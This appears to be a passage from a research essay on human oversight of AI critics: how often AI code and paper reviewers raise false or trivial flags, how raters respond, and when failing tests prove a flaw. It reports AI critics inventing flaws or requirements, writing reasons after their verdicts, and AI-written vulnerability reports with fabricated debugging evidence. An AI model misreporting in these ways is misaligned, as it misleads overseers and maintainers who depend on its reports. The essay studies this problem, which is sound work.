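The explanations also differed in how easily people could check them. One explanation responded to a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. It quoted a sentence from one of the documents saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much in three years or less, and a participant could open the document and look for the quotation. The reasoning in the Google DeepMind experiment also cited quotations but mostly summarised them, so a rater had to work out whether the summary was fair. Reasons may mislead less when they consist largely of evidence, but no experiment here varied this alone.

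The LSAT questions fit this idea because readers could check a language model's argument against the question itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that participants who read those arguments were the only group to score higher than the AI system.

Finally, participants in *Show me the evidence* could choose to do more research, whereas raters in the other experiments who doubted the AI system had to give the opposite verdict or say that they could not judge. Someone who finds an explanation suspicious but cannot refute it might well choose more research if they could, but otherwise agree with the AI system. A programmer reading a flag on a colleague's code can usually ask a question before deciding, but a person comparing two chatbot answers for RLHF may have no such option.

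The researchers introduced that choice after a small pilot in which people judged whether each claim was true or false. In the first three sessions, participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI system's verdict and explanation, because the documents settled the question. The new wording drew their attention back to the AI system. So the effect of an explanation may depend partly on the question raters are asked. They may be more likely to assess a critic's argument when asked whether its flag is correct than when asked whether the work is correct, because they can answer the second question by checking the work itself.

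## How often are AI critiques false or trivial, and how often do raters accept them?

AI critics vary widely in how often they are wrong. In one 2026 test, different models rejected from 2% to 59% of correct work. Researchers know much less about how often people believe false flags. The two rates need to be measured separately because the damage depends on both. In the example of 100 flags, raters who saw bare flags believed 16 of the 40 false ones. If a better critic raised only 20 false flags but gave such persuasive reasons that raters accepted 80% of them, raters would still believe 16.

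### Critiques of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise short summaries, each of which covered one aspect of a text. One critique pointed out that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting was a video game. People who saw such critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped raters find deliberate, misleading flaws 50% more often in summaries written by other people.

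Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came from the model. They adopted roughly as many of its criticisms as unaided people found in total. This implies that they found only about half as many flaws on their own as unaided people did, so the model's criticisms partly replaced their own search.

These results count the flaws that people found, but do not give the share of false criticisms that people adopted. Some criticisms were probably false, because the model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect. A separate score could then filter out bad critiques. The labels used for that score recorded only whether a critique was valid and helpful, so a "no" could mean that the criticism was false or that it was unimportant.

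### Grading CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues measured false and trivial criticisms separately. Their contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique on whether it contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one "fake problem", meaning a hallucinated flaw. Both ratings used a scale from 1 (no) through 4 (unsure) to 7 (yes).

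The resulting rates are easy to misread because they describe whole critiques rather than individual comments. In its usual setting, CriticGPT wrote about four comments per critique. If each comment independently had a 10% chance of being false, 34% of critiques would contain at least one false comment. A critic that writes more comments will therefore score worse on this measure even if each comment is just as reliable.

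Contractors also had to judge whether a critique had found the real bugs, which was difficult with ordinary chatbot answers. Many contain no serious bug, and when one does, a contractor may not notice that the critique missed it, or may be unable to tell whether an obscure claim is right. So McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in answers. The contractor described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The description then served as an answer key. Contractors agreed with each other more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it contained a nitpick.

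However, the answer key shows only whether the critique caught the planted bug, not whether the other three comments are true. A contractor still has to judge those. A persuasive hallucination might fool the contractor, as it would any other rater, and the contractor might also mark a true but obscure comment as fake. The measured hallucination rate could therefore be too low or too high.

### What people did with a ready-made critique

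McAleese and colleagues tested people and CriticGPT together by pre-filling the contractor's answer box with CriticGPT's critique. The contractor, who could run the code and consult manuals, then turned it into a final review. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them. They less often reworded comments or added their own.

By this measure, the contractors did not simply approve everything they saw. But the researchers did not sort the kept and deleted comments by whether they were true, so the valid-flag acceptance rate (H) and the false-flag acceptance rate (F) are unknown. The format also favoured acceptance, because comments were kept unless a contractor deleted them.

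The error rates of the finished critiques give some indirect evidence. Contractors working alone wrote the fewest hallucinated problems and nitpicks, followed by contractors with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT without the special training. The paper shows these rates in a bar chart without printed figures, and describes the absolute rate for its critics as still quite high. The teams therefore removed some of CriticGPT's errors, but their reviews still contained more than those of unaided contractors. Since contractors seldom added comments, most of the excess probably came from false or trivial comments they left in.

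### Catching bugs and inventing them

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to mention any given bug, and the more likely it is to include something false. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this balance. For each answer, the critic generated 28 candidate critiques of different lengths, and a program chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length modifier × number of quoted passages

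The predicted rating came from a model trained on the contractors' overall scores. Each quoted passage of code had a comment attached, so a larger modifier favoured critiques with more comments. The researchers varied the modifier and found that CriticGPT could miss fewer serious problems only by producing more hallucinations and nitpicks.

Contractors working with CriticGPT produced fewer spurious comments than the critic alone would have at the same level of thoroughness. Deleting comments at random would presumably have removed true and false ones alike, with no gain over a shorter critique. This is the best sign in the study that people could tell some of the bad comments from the good ones, though it does not show how many.

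Nobody knows which point on the curve is best for training a chatbot. To find out, a developer would have to collect new human labels and train a separate chatbot for each point, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They assumed that the chatbot will improve if people catch more bugs.

One of their own experiments gives some reason for caution about that assumption. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming-competition problem, one known to be correct and the other known to be incorrect, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find errors that people struggled to see, and the critic usually missed them too. A stronger critic might have helped, but success with planted bugs did not carry over to these harder cases.

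### A second look at "flawless" answers

CriticGPT examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated flawless. Most of the training data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

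Some of that difference is probably real, since the first annotators must have missed some errors. But the two percentages cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only answers in which the critic reported a problem. If the critic reported problems in half of all the answers, for example, the contractors would have marked down 12% of the whole set.

There was also no answer key. Contractors would have lowered the rating whether they confirmed a real problem or believed a hallucinated one, so a rise from 6% fits both the checking hypothesis and the persuasion hypothesis. The comparison would have been much more informative if some of the answers had been known to be correct. In the other 76% of cases, either the reported problem was false or minor, or the contractor wrongly dismissed it. The figure is consistent with any mixture of these two explanations, which have opposite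 implications for how people should treat a critic.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

Using work known to be correct solves part of this problem, because any claim of a bug is then false. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) assembled 114 pairs of circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. Both designs in a pair were attempts at the same specification, but only one passed its simulation tests. Most of the bugs were genuine mistakes by code-writing models. Twelve models then reviewed the designs one at a time, without running anything, and gave a verdict and a short reason for each.

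Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they varied much more in how often they rejected correct ones. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, missed 26% of the buggy designs and rejected 41% of the correct ones. In total, the twelve models made 325 wrong rejections and missed 59 bugs.

Half of the designs in the benchmark are buggy, which makes the critics look more reliable than they would on mostly correct work. The last two columns below are calculated from each model's error rates.

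| Model | Correct designs rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong, if half of designs are buggy | The same, if one in ten is buggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 12% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 23% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 37% | 84% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs, but if only one design in ten were buggy, more than half of its rejections would be false. To decide how far to trust a critic, a team therefore needs to know how often its own work contains bugs, as well as the critic's benchmark score.

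In the wrong rejections, models repeatedly misapplied rules of the language, objected to legal constructs, or invented requirements about timing and resets. Invented requirements seem especially hard for a rater to catch, because the critic may describe the code accurately and the rater has to check the specification to learn that the missing feature was never required.

Mahmud also tested whether planted bugs are a fair substitute for real ones. On 42 designs with both kinds, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, each of which changed a single detail such as an operator. CriticGPT's planted bugs were probably not easier than real ones, since the contractors made them deliberately hard and people found them harder to spot than natural bugs. Planted bugs evidently vary widely in difficulty, so a critic's catch rate means little unless we know how the bugs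 were planted.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A model that rejects nearly every design will reject most buggy ones, whether or not it has found the bugs. Mahmud therefore examined the reasons given for all 1,309 correct rejections. AI judges compared each reason with the known defect, and a person checked the reasons they classed as false. The reason identified the real defect in 94% of cases. Weaker models did worse. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design that handled its reset signal wrongly, but they blamed a legal construct and never mentioned the reset.

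A careful rater who checks the reason given in such a critique will find that it is false, and may then approve a design that really is broken, while a less careful rater who believes the critic will reach the right verdict. If only the final verdict were scored, checking would appear to have done harm, even though the careful rater was right about the only flaw the critic named. This is one reason to score individual flags as well as verdicts on the whole work.

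The same study casts some doubt on written reasons in general. The models normally had to give their verdict first and their reason second. When Mahmud reversed the order and asked them to trace the circuit's behaviour before deciding, three of the weaker models became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate, mainly because they rejected fewer correct designs. Asking them to trace the behaviour after the verdict did not help. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one, as when Gemma 4 approved a circuit and then explained why it was buggy.

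A reason that a model writes after its verdict may only defend a decision it has already made. Whether the reason or the verdict came first mattered little for models that already reason at length before answering. But a rater usually sees only the finished critique, and cannot tell whether the reasoning led to the flag or followed it.

### False criticism in peer review

No simulator can settle which criticisms of a scientific paper are true, so *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each criticism was valid. The study compared five AI reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 machine learning papers. The judge classed about 3.6% of the flaws reported by one system, Reviewer2, as hallucinated, and about 16.2% of those reported by another, CycleReviewer. All of the hallucinated flaws were minor.

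Reviewer2 also found 64% of the critical flaws in a pool of accepted criticisms from human and AI reviews, while human reviewers found 31%. A system that catches more flaws than another therefore need not invent more, even if a single system does both when it writes more.

These rates are uncertain. When 15 experienced researchers checked criticisms from 25 of the papers, they agreed with the AI judge about validity 78% of the time. A judge that disagrees with experts on about a fifth of cases can't reliably measure a hallucination rate of 4%. The judge found no hallucinated critical flaws, but it may have missed some, because a serious-sounding but false objection to a method is hard to refute.

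Loc and colleagues found that human reviewers identified significantly more critical flaws in papers that the conferences later rejected than in papers they accepted. None of the five AI systems showed a significant difference. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, and the human reviews helped to decide it, so this comparison favours the humans. But a critic that finds about as many critical flaws in good papers as in bad ones gives an editor little help in choosing between them.

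Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, tested whether AI models can detect false statements in reviews, which a model would need to do to remove false criticisms before anyone reads them. They inserted false statements, such as wrong numbers and invented comparisons, into human-written reviews and asked models to identify the altered reviews. GPT-5.2 identified 89% of them, but its overall scores imply that it also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. Models trained specifically for the task did much better. The best identified 85% of the altered reviews, and 96% of the reviews it flagged had been altered.

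Detection was less successful outside the artificial data. Annotators found 20 false claims among 1,161 authentic reviews. A trained detector recovered all 20, but with a false-alarm rate of 22%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector would have raised about 250 false alarms. These figures don't measure how often AI reviewers hallucinate, because people wrote the original reviews. But they suggest that an automatic filter for false criticism could discard a lot of fair criticism.

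### Experts and planted AI errors

None of these studies measured F for people reading genuine AI critiques. Saunders and colleagues counted the flaws found, and McAleese and colleagues counted deletions without checking which were justified. The hardware and peer review benchmarks had no human raters deciding whether to accept a flag. The MIT Solve experiment compared people's rejections with a panel's opinion, which is a weaker standard than a known flaw.

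*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides the nearest measurement. The researchers built an AI judge for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without AI help. They then saw the AI judge's score and written rationale for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI judge's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points. Their instructions warned participants that the judge might be wrong, but didn't mention the altered scores.

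The experts caught 44% of the 26 usable planted errors, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI judge's correct scores. If acceptance is defined loosely as any rating above 2, including a neutral 3, they accepted 90% of correct scores (H) and 56% of planted errors (F). This gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.7, so the experts could distinguish good AI scores from bad ones to some extent, but were lenient.

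The experts caught 40% of the planted errors that were too critical (17 errors) and 51% of those that were too generous (nine errors). This would fit the idea that people reject unfair praise more readily than unfair criticism. But with so few errors, a couple of unusually obvious ones could have produced the difference. Detection also depended heavily on the size of the error, with the experts catching 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

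The experts rarely adopted the AI's errors, even when they failed to catch them. They revised 21% of the ratings for which the AI score was a planted error, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the error, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings. But these experts had already watched the video and committed to a rating, which people reading a flag usually have not done.

Having already given a rating can also keep people from taking good advice. The AI judge detected an error in one biology video, which placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts had initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues found that experts revised their ratings about equally rarely whether the AI judge was right or wrong. Every score came with a rationale, so the study cannot show whether the rationales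 helped the experts or made them more lenient.

### What a changed line of code proves

Software companies have far more data on how people respond to AI flags, because programmers leave a record when they close a comment or edit the code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. This doesn't necessarily mean that about three-quarters of the comments were right.

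The figure supports no such conclusion. The share of comments that developers act on is

share of true flags × H + share of false flags × F

Developers who check comments fairly well can have the same resolution rate as developers who hardly distinguish true comments from false ones. If 90% of the comments were true, and developers acted on 80% of those and 18% of the false ones, the resolution rate would be 73.8%. It would also be 73.8% if only half of the comments were true, and developers acted on 80% of those and about 68% of the false ones.

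An edit after a comment does not prove that the comment was right. A programmer who believes the false flag that `n_lists` crashes when n is 0 might add a special case for 0 and close the comment, which then counts as resolved. A study that infers validity from edits would record this successful deception as a useful review. It could also miss correct comments, because a busy programmer may close or ignore them without changing anything.

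Even when a review comment is right, the edit made in response may not fix the problem. In Alenezi's main example, a function should reject quantities of zero or less, and a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The programmer reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated on the review platform but doesn't change what the function does. A later edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third edit fixes the problem, and a fourth reintroduces it.

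Alenezi simulated many such histories and tested a rule that counts a concern as resolved once the commented line has changed. In 73% of the cases where the problem was still present, the rule counted it as resolved. That percentage depends on the simulation's invented mix of edits, so it doesn't estimate the error rate on real platforms. The simulation does show that the rule can fail badly in both directions, because it also missed some real fixes where the programmer added code around the commented line without changing it. Alenezi also puts concerns that were wrong from the start in a separate category that never counts as a repair. This category matters most for judging critics.

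*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) counts how often developers address comments from AI agents and analyzes the discussions around unresolved ones. Analyzing the discussions improves on counts alone because a developer's objection can reveal that a comment was false, but it misses false comments that nobody disputed.

In the 2026 survey by Newman, Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill, 35% of respondents said they encountered inaccurate AI comments at least half of the time. More respondents, 53%, said comments were too wordy or complex that often, and 28% said the same of feedback that was hard or slow to verify. One developer interviewed for the study described comments that make no sense, although "superficially it might make sense and people go ahead and change the code".

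In the same survey, 89% of those who answered a question about AI comments said they had checked whether such comments were valid or relevant. This suggests they intend to check, but it does not measure how well they do so. Some may also have learned to disregard the critic. One interviewee said early versions of a review bot had been so noisy that people would ignore it. If so, a high rate of false flags can lower both F and H, because people stop listening. An acceptance rate measured with one critic may therefore not apply to a better one.

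### Why nitpicks survive checking

A nitpick, unlike a hallucinated flaw, turns out to be true when a rater checks it. CriticGPT's review of the function for opening files in `/safedir` identified a real security hole, but it also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, which ignores anyone who needs to write to them. A rater can confirm within seconds that the code opens files only for reading. However, the user had never mentioned writing, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT exaggerated the severity of its other complaints about this program.

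Stronger evidence would not expose the exaggeration. The critic could supply a short program that tries to write to the file and fails, but the user may not have wanted the code to do that. To dismiss the complaint, the rater has to know what the code is for, and checking the critic's facts does not show that. Seeing those facts confirmed might even make the complaint seem more serious, though none of these studies tested this.

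The usual measurements also don't separate nitpicks from serious flaws. H counts every true flag, so a rater gets credit for accepting a nitpick. Suppose 30 of the 60 true flags in the 100-flag example are nitpicks. The raters with a runnable test, who accept 90% of true flags, would accept about 27 of these nitpicks but only 4 hallucinated flaws. If they mark work down for every flag they accept, most of their unfair deductions will come from nitpicks, even though they were right to judge those flags true.

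Nitpicks also appear to be common. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of respondents said that AI comments were nitpicking at least half of the time, and 35% said they were inaccurate that often. An experiment could ask raters about truth and importance separately, as Kim and colleagues did with criticisms of papers, but there is no firm answer key for importance. When researchers checked the AI judge in *PRISM*, their agreement with it on the seriousness of flaws was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An experimenter would therefore need several experts to rate the importance of each flag, and would have to treat flags the experts disagree on as disputed instead of counting the rater's answer as an error.

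## When does a failing test or counterexample prove the flaw?

A failing test proves a flaw if the test runs, fails for the reason the critic gives, and checks something the task requires. A computer can usually determine whether a test runs and where it fails. Someone who knows what the work is for has to decide what the task requires, and many of the disputes over AI-written evidence in 2026 have been about those requirements.

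### One bad input is enough

Someone who approves a program is claiming, at least roughly, that it gives the right result for every input it should handle. One such input with a wrong result is enough to refute that claim.

An input that exposes a bug can be very hard to find and very easy to check. For example, a function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input pairs, and a computer that tried a million of them per second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. If the function goes wrong on only one pair, finding it takes insight or luck, but a rater who has the pair can confirm the error with one run.

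An unsuccessful search for a counterexample does not show that a program is correct. If one input in 10,000 triggers a bug, a critic that tries 1,000 random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time.

A missing counterexample doesn't show that a flag is false, either. Suppose the critic in the 100-flag example can supply a working test for 40 of its 60 true flags and none of its 40 false ones. Of the 60 flags without a test, 20 are true. That is a third, compared with 60% of all flags, so a missing test is a good reason for doubt. But a rater who dismissed every untested flag would miss 20 real flaws.

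### Testing the list function

The function `n_lists` returns `[[]] * n`, a list that contains the same inner list n times. Here are three tests a critic might write for it. An `assert` line reports an error if the comparison after it is false, and `None` is Python's marker for "no value".

```python
def test_lists_are_separate():
    lists = n_lists(2)
    lists[0].append("a")
    assert lists[1] == []

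def test_zero_lists():
    assert n_lists(0) == []

def test_two_lists():
    assert n_lists(2) == [None, None]
```

| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| `test_lists_are_separate` | Fails: the other list also contains "a" | The flag about shared lists is true |
| `test_zero_lists` | Passes | The flag about a crash at n = 0 is false |
| `test_two_lists` | Fails: the function returns two empty lists | Nothing, because nobody asked for `None` |

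The passing test refutes the crash flag only because the flag specifies a particular input. If the critic had written "this crashes on some inputs", a successful run with n = 0 would not have refuted the claim.

The two failures look alike on a screen, so a rater who only looks for a failure will accept a good objection and a baseless one with equal confidence. Three questions separate them:

- Does the test run? A critic can report a result without having run anything, so the rater, or a program that the rater trusts, has to repeat the run.
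- Does it fail for the stated reason? Suppose the critic had called `n_lists(1)` in the test for shared lists. There would be no other list to look at, and Python would stop with an error whether or not the function shares its lists. The flag would still be true, but the test would not support it.
- Does the task require what the test checks for? The user asked for a list of lists, and `None` is not a list.

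Running the test on a repaired version of the program helps show whether it failed for the stated reason. `[[] for _ in range(n)]` creates separate lists, and the test for shared lists passes on it. The faulty test with n = 1 still fails, which shows that sharing did not cause its failure. Anthropic built tools that apply this principle to AI-written repairs. The tools check whether the original bug still occurs after a proposed fix and run the project's other tests to see whether the fix broke something else.

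But this method works only if the repair is right. If the critic "repairs" the function as `[None] * n`, the test that expects `None` will fail before the change and pass after it. The test and the repair contain the same misunderstanding, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

Even the good test involves some interpretation. The user asked for n lists and never mentioned changing them, and someone who only reads the lists would never notice that they are shared. But most programmers would expect separate lists, so the test assumes little beyond what the user wrote.

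### Who decides what the right output is?

Software testers call whatever determines the correct output an oracle, and the difficulty of getting a reliable one is the oracle problem. The problem hardly arises for crashes, because almost no program should crash on ordinary input. For other flaws, the oracle may be the user's request, the documentation or another solution to the same task, and any of these can be incomplete or wrong. The simulation tests that sorted Mahmud's circuit designs into correct and buggy were also an oracle, and were only as reliable as the people or programs that wrote them. When a critic writes both a flag and its test, it also supplies the oracle, so the test checks the work against the critic's own opinion of the right output.

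*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how much can depend on the oracle. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) each reviewed the same 90 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, at three effort settings, for 810 reviews in all. The patches were for Django, a Python framework for building websites, and each was meant to resolve an issue reported to the project. The models could run the code and write their own tests, but they could not see the project's official fix or the tests that would score them.

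All 90 patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Under SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests, 60 counted as wrong and 30 as correct. The stricter tests were derived from the official fixes, so a patch could fail for differing from the official fix in a way the issue allowed.

After the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11. They relabeled eight "wrong" patches as correct, even though each had failed a test. In seven of these cases, the test checked an implementation detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. In the eighth, the test itself was broken. They relabeled three "correct" patches as wrong because each failed on an input that the official fix handled but no test had tried.

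The new labels also made the reviewers look more reliable, although the reviews themselves hadn't changed. Under the old labels, reviewers had rejected the patch in 37 of 270 reviews of correct patches, or 14%. Under the new labels, it was 27 of 315, or 9%.

Even the remaining 27 false alarms were mostly not hallucinations. Language models classified the main objection in each:

| Main objection | False alarms |
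|---|---|
| A real defect that the official fix shares | 18 |
| A real defect outside what the issue asks | 5 |
| A real defect within the issue | 1 |
| A defect that does not occur | 1 |
| Impossible to verify from the material | 2 |

So in most cases the AI reviewer had flagged a real defect, but the flag was labelled false, usually because the official fix had the same defect. An experiment that used these labels to measure the false-flag acceptance rate (F) would penalise raters for believing true statements about the code.

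Some of these disagreements occurred even when the review included a reproduction, meaning an input with its output or a command with its result. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included one and 16 did not, so at least 11 of the 27 false alarms must have come with a reproduction.

The same uncertainty affects the flaws that the models let through. At every setting they accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, but in 111 of those 290 acceptances, the model's review described the defect that the failing test checks for. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the reviewers, later judged whether the issue required the tested behaviour. It found that the issue clearly did for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and did not for 32. At high effort, Opus had accepted one of the 6 and 17 of the 32, so it may have been right about many of the patches it seemed to get wrong. That explanation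 is plausible but not well established, because no person checked the judgements, and a model that overlooks a requirement when reviewing might well overlook it again when judging.

### Artificial set-ups and unstable results

A test can also fail under conditions that never arise in use. Changing the conditions is sometimes legitimate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes tests of the barrier that separates the part of Firefox that displays websites from the rest of the browser. The AI model may alter Firefox's own code in these tests, but only inside the part that the barrier is supposed to contain. This set-up is artificial, but it matches a danger the barrier exists to handle. By contrast, when Anthropic tested whether Claude could turn known Firefox bugs into attacks, it disclosed that the two successes worked only in an environment that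 lacked some of the browser's normal protections. The results are some evidence of the model's ability, but they don't show that the same attacks would have worked against ordinary users. A rater therefore needs to know what was changed for a test.

Some tests also give different results from run to run, because they depend on timing, chance or another computer. Repeating them helps, since a test that fails by chance one time in five will fail three times in a row less than 1% of the time. Shen and colleagues ran both sets of tests three times on each patch, and all 90 patches in the final sample got the same label every time.

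Repeating a test cannot catch an error that occurs on every run, however, and Shen and colleagues also had an error of this kind. Their program for reading the results missed failures that Django reports only at the end of its log. As a result, it recorded three patches labelled wrong as having passed, and the researchers replaced them. The models later reviewed these three patches and accepted them in all 27 reviews. One patch turned out to be correct when the labels were rechecked, but the other two were wrong.

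### Do reviewers trust tests that an AI wrote?

Programmers say they are wary of tests in AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody must approve before they enter a shared program. Each person answered the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. One question asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it:

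| | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Being able to reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |

Of the respondents, 44 named tests for human-written changes and their own reasoning for AI-written ones. Only six switched in the opposite direction.

Respondents still used tests, and more of them run or inspect tests to check complicated logic in AI-written changes (65.0%) than in human-written ones (52.1%). Rahman and colleagues explain that a test can help someone investigate a change without being enough to justify approving it. Nearly twice as many respondents would also rewrite some of the logic themselves when the change is AI-written (20.5%, compared with 11.1%), which is a laborious way to get an oracle that does not come from the AI.

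Of the 158 people who said AI-written changes were harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, such as shallow tests or overconfident explanations. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Rahman and colleagues note that the survey does not show that AI-written tests are less reliable than others.

It also records what people say, which may differ from what they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers' habits have also been changing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the AI-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human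 review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for human-written pull requests.

This distrust may matter less for flags. An author's tests normally pass, and as explained earlier, a passing test is weak evidence whoever wrote it. An AI system that misread the task may write wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong result. A critic's test fails, and once a rater has run it and agrees with what it checks, they no longer need to trust the critic. The survey did not ask about tests attached to objections, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would dismiss them because of who wrote them.

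### Reports of security flaws

Maintainers of widely used software have more experience with AI-written flags than almost anybody else, because strangers send them reports of vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit). The best-documented case is curl, a tool with many billions of installations that transfers data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about the reports all along.

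The early AI-written reports often contained convincing but invented evidence. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyses one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the AI had made up the record of a debugging session that supposedly showed the crash. Until somebody runs the evidence in such a report, it is only a written argument, even though it looks executable. According to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a Russian news report, Stenberg said in January 2026 that the share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities had fallen from over 15% to under 5%. The curl project stopped paying rewards on 1 February.

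Other projects made reproductions a condition of their rewards. In March, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) began to require simple, reproducible test cases and gave reports without credible evidence a much lower priority. In May, GitHub began to require a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve.

The effects of these rules are hard to judge because the models improved in the same months. By October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports to curl had practically disappeared since the spring, and that reports often came with good reproductions. He added that preparing a reproduction used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". A reproduction is therefore weaker evidence of the reporter's care than it once was, though it is just as useful to whoever runs it.

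The requirement did not stop the influx of AI-generated reports everywhere. Two months after GitHub introduced its rule, Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that the company had split its programme into a public and a private scheme. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its programme for open-source software because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

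The Firefox team had the clearest success with reproductions. In its early experiments, older models looked for flaws by reading the code and produced too many false alarms to be practical. In February 2026, Anthropic sent the team 112 reports that Claude had helped to produce. The reports included small test cases that let engineers verify each issue quickly, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, and the first fixes followed within hours. The reports led to 22 recorded vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs.

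Mozilla then built its own system, in which an AI model proposes a flaw and has to write and run a test that demonstrates it. In April the team fixed 423 security bugs, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of them. Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of using them but doesn't separate their effects, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the tests contributed.

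### Real bugs that were not vulnerabilities

At curl, the difficulty moved from whether the reported behaviour was real to whether it mattered. On 5 November 2026 the project received 45 reported vulnerabilities from an Anthropic service that scans open-source software, along with reproductions and, in many cases, suggested repairs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

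| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
| A bug but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Each report contained two claims, one about curl's behaviour and one about security. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real bug, but only five (11%) identified a real vulnerability. A reproduction can show that curl does something unexpected, but not that the behaviour breaks a security guarantee.

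The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing curl's correct behaviour with an inferior alternative, which would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. This is the `[None] * n` problem again, but here a maintainer who trusted the suggested repair would have made real software less safe.

The project had also recently raised its requirements for the lowest grade of vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Even so, 80% of these reports described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, compared with an average of about 43% among vulnerability reports earlier in 2026. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too readily.

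GitHub had noticed the same pattern in May. Many reports accurately described how a user could be harmed after choosing to trust malicious material, but GitHub's rules leave that choice to the user. More evidence would not have settled these cases, because the reporter and the company agreed on what happened but disagreed about who was responsible for preventing it.

Mozilla avoids some of this in Firefox by deciding in advance to rate certain memory errors as serious whenever a standard checking tool detects them. It assumes, without waiting for proof, that an attacker might be able to use any of them. This will sometimes overrate a bug, but it gives the critic and the engineers the same standard for what counts as a serious bug, so a test can settle nearly everything. A team that uses AI critics could do the same for other kinds of flaws by writing down beforehand which behaviours count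 as errors.

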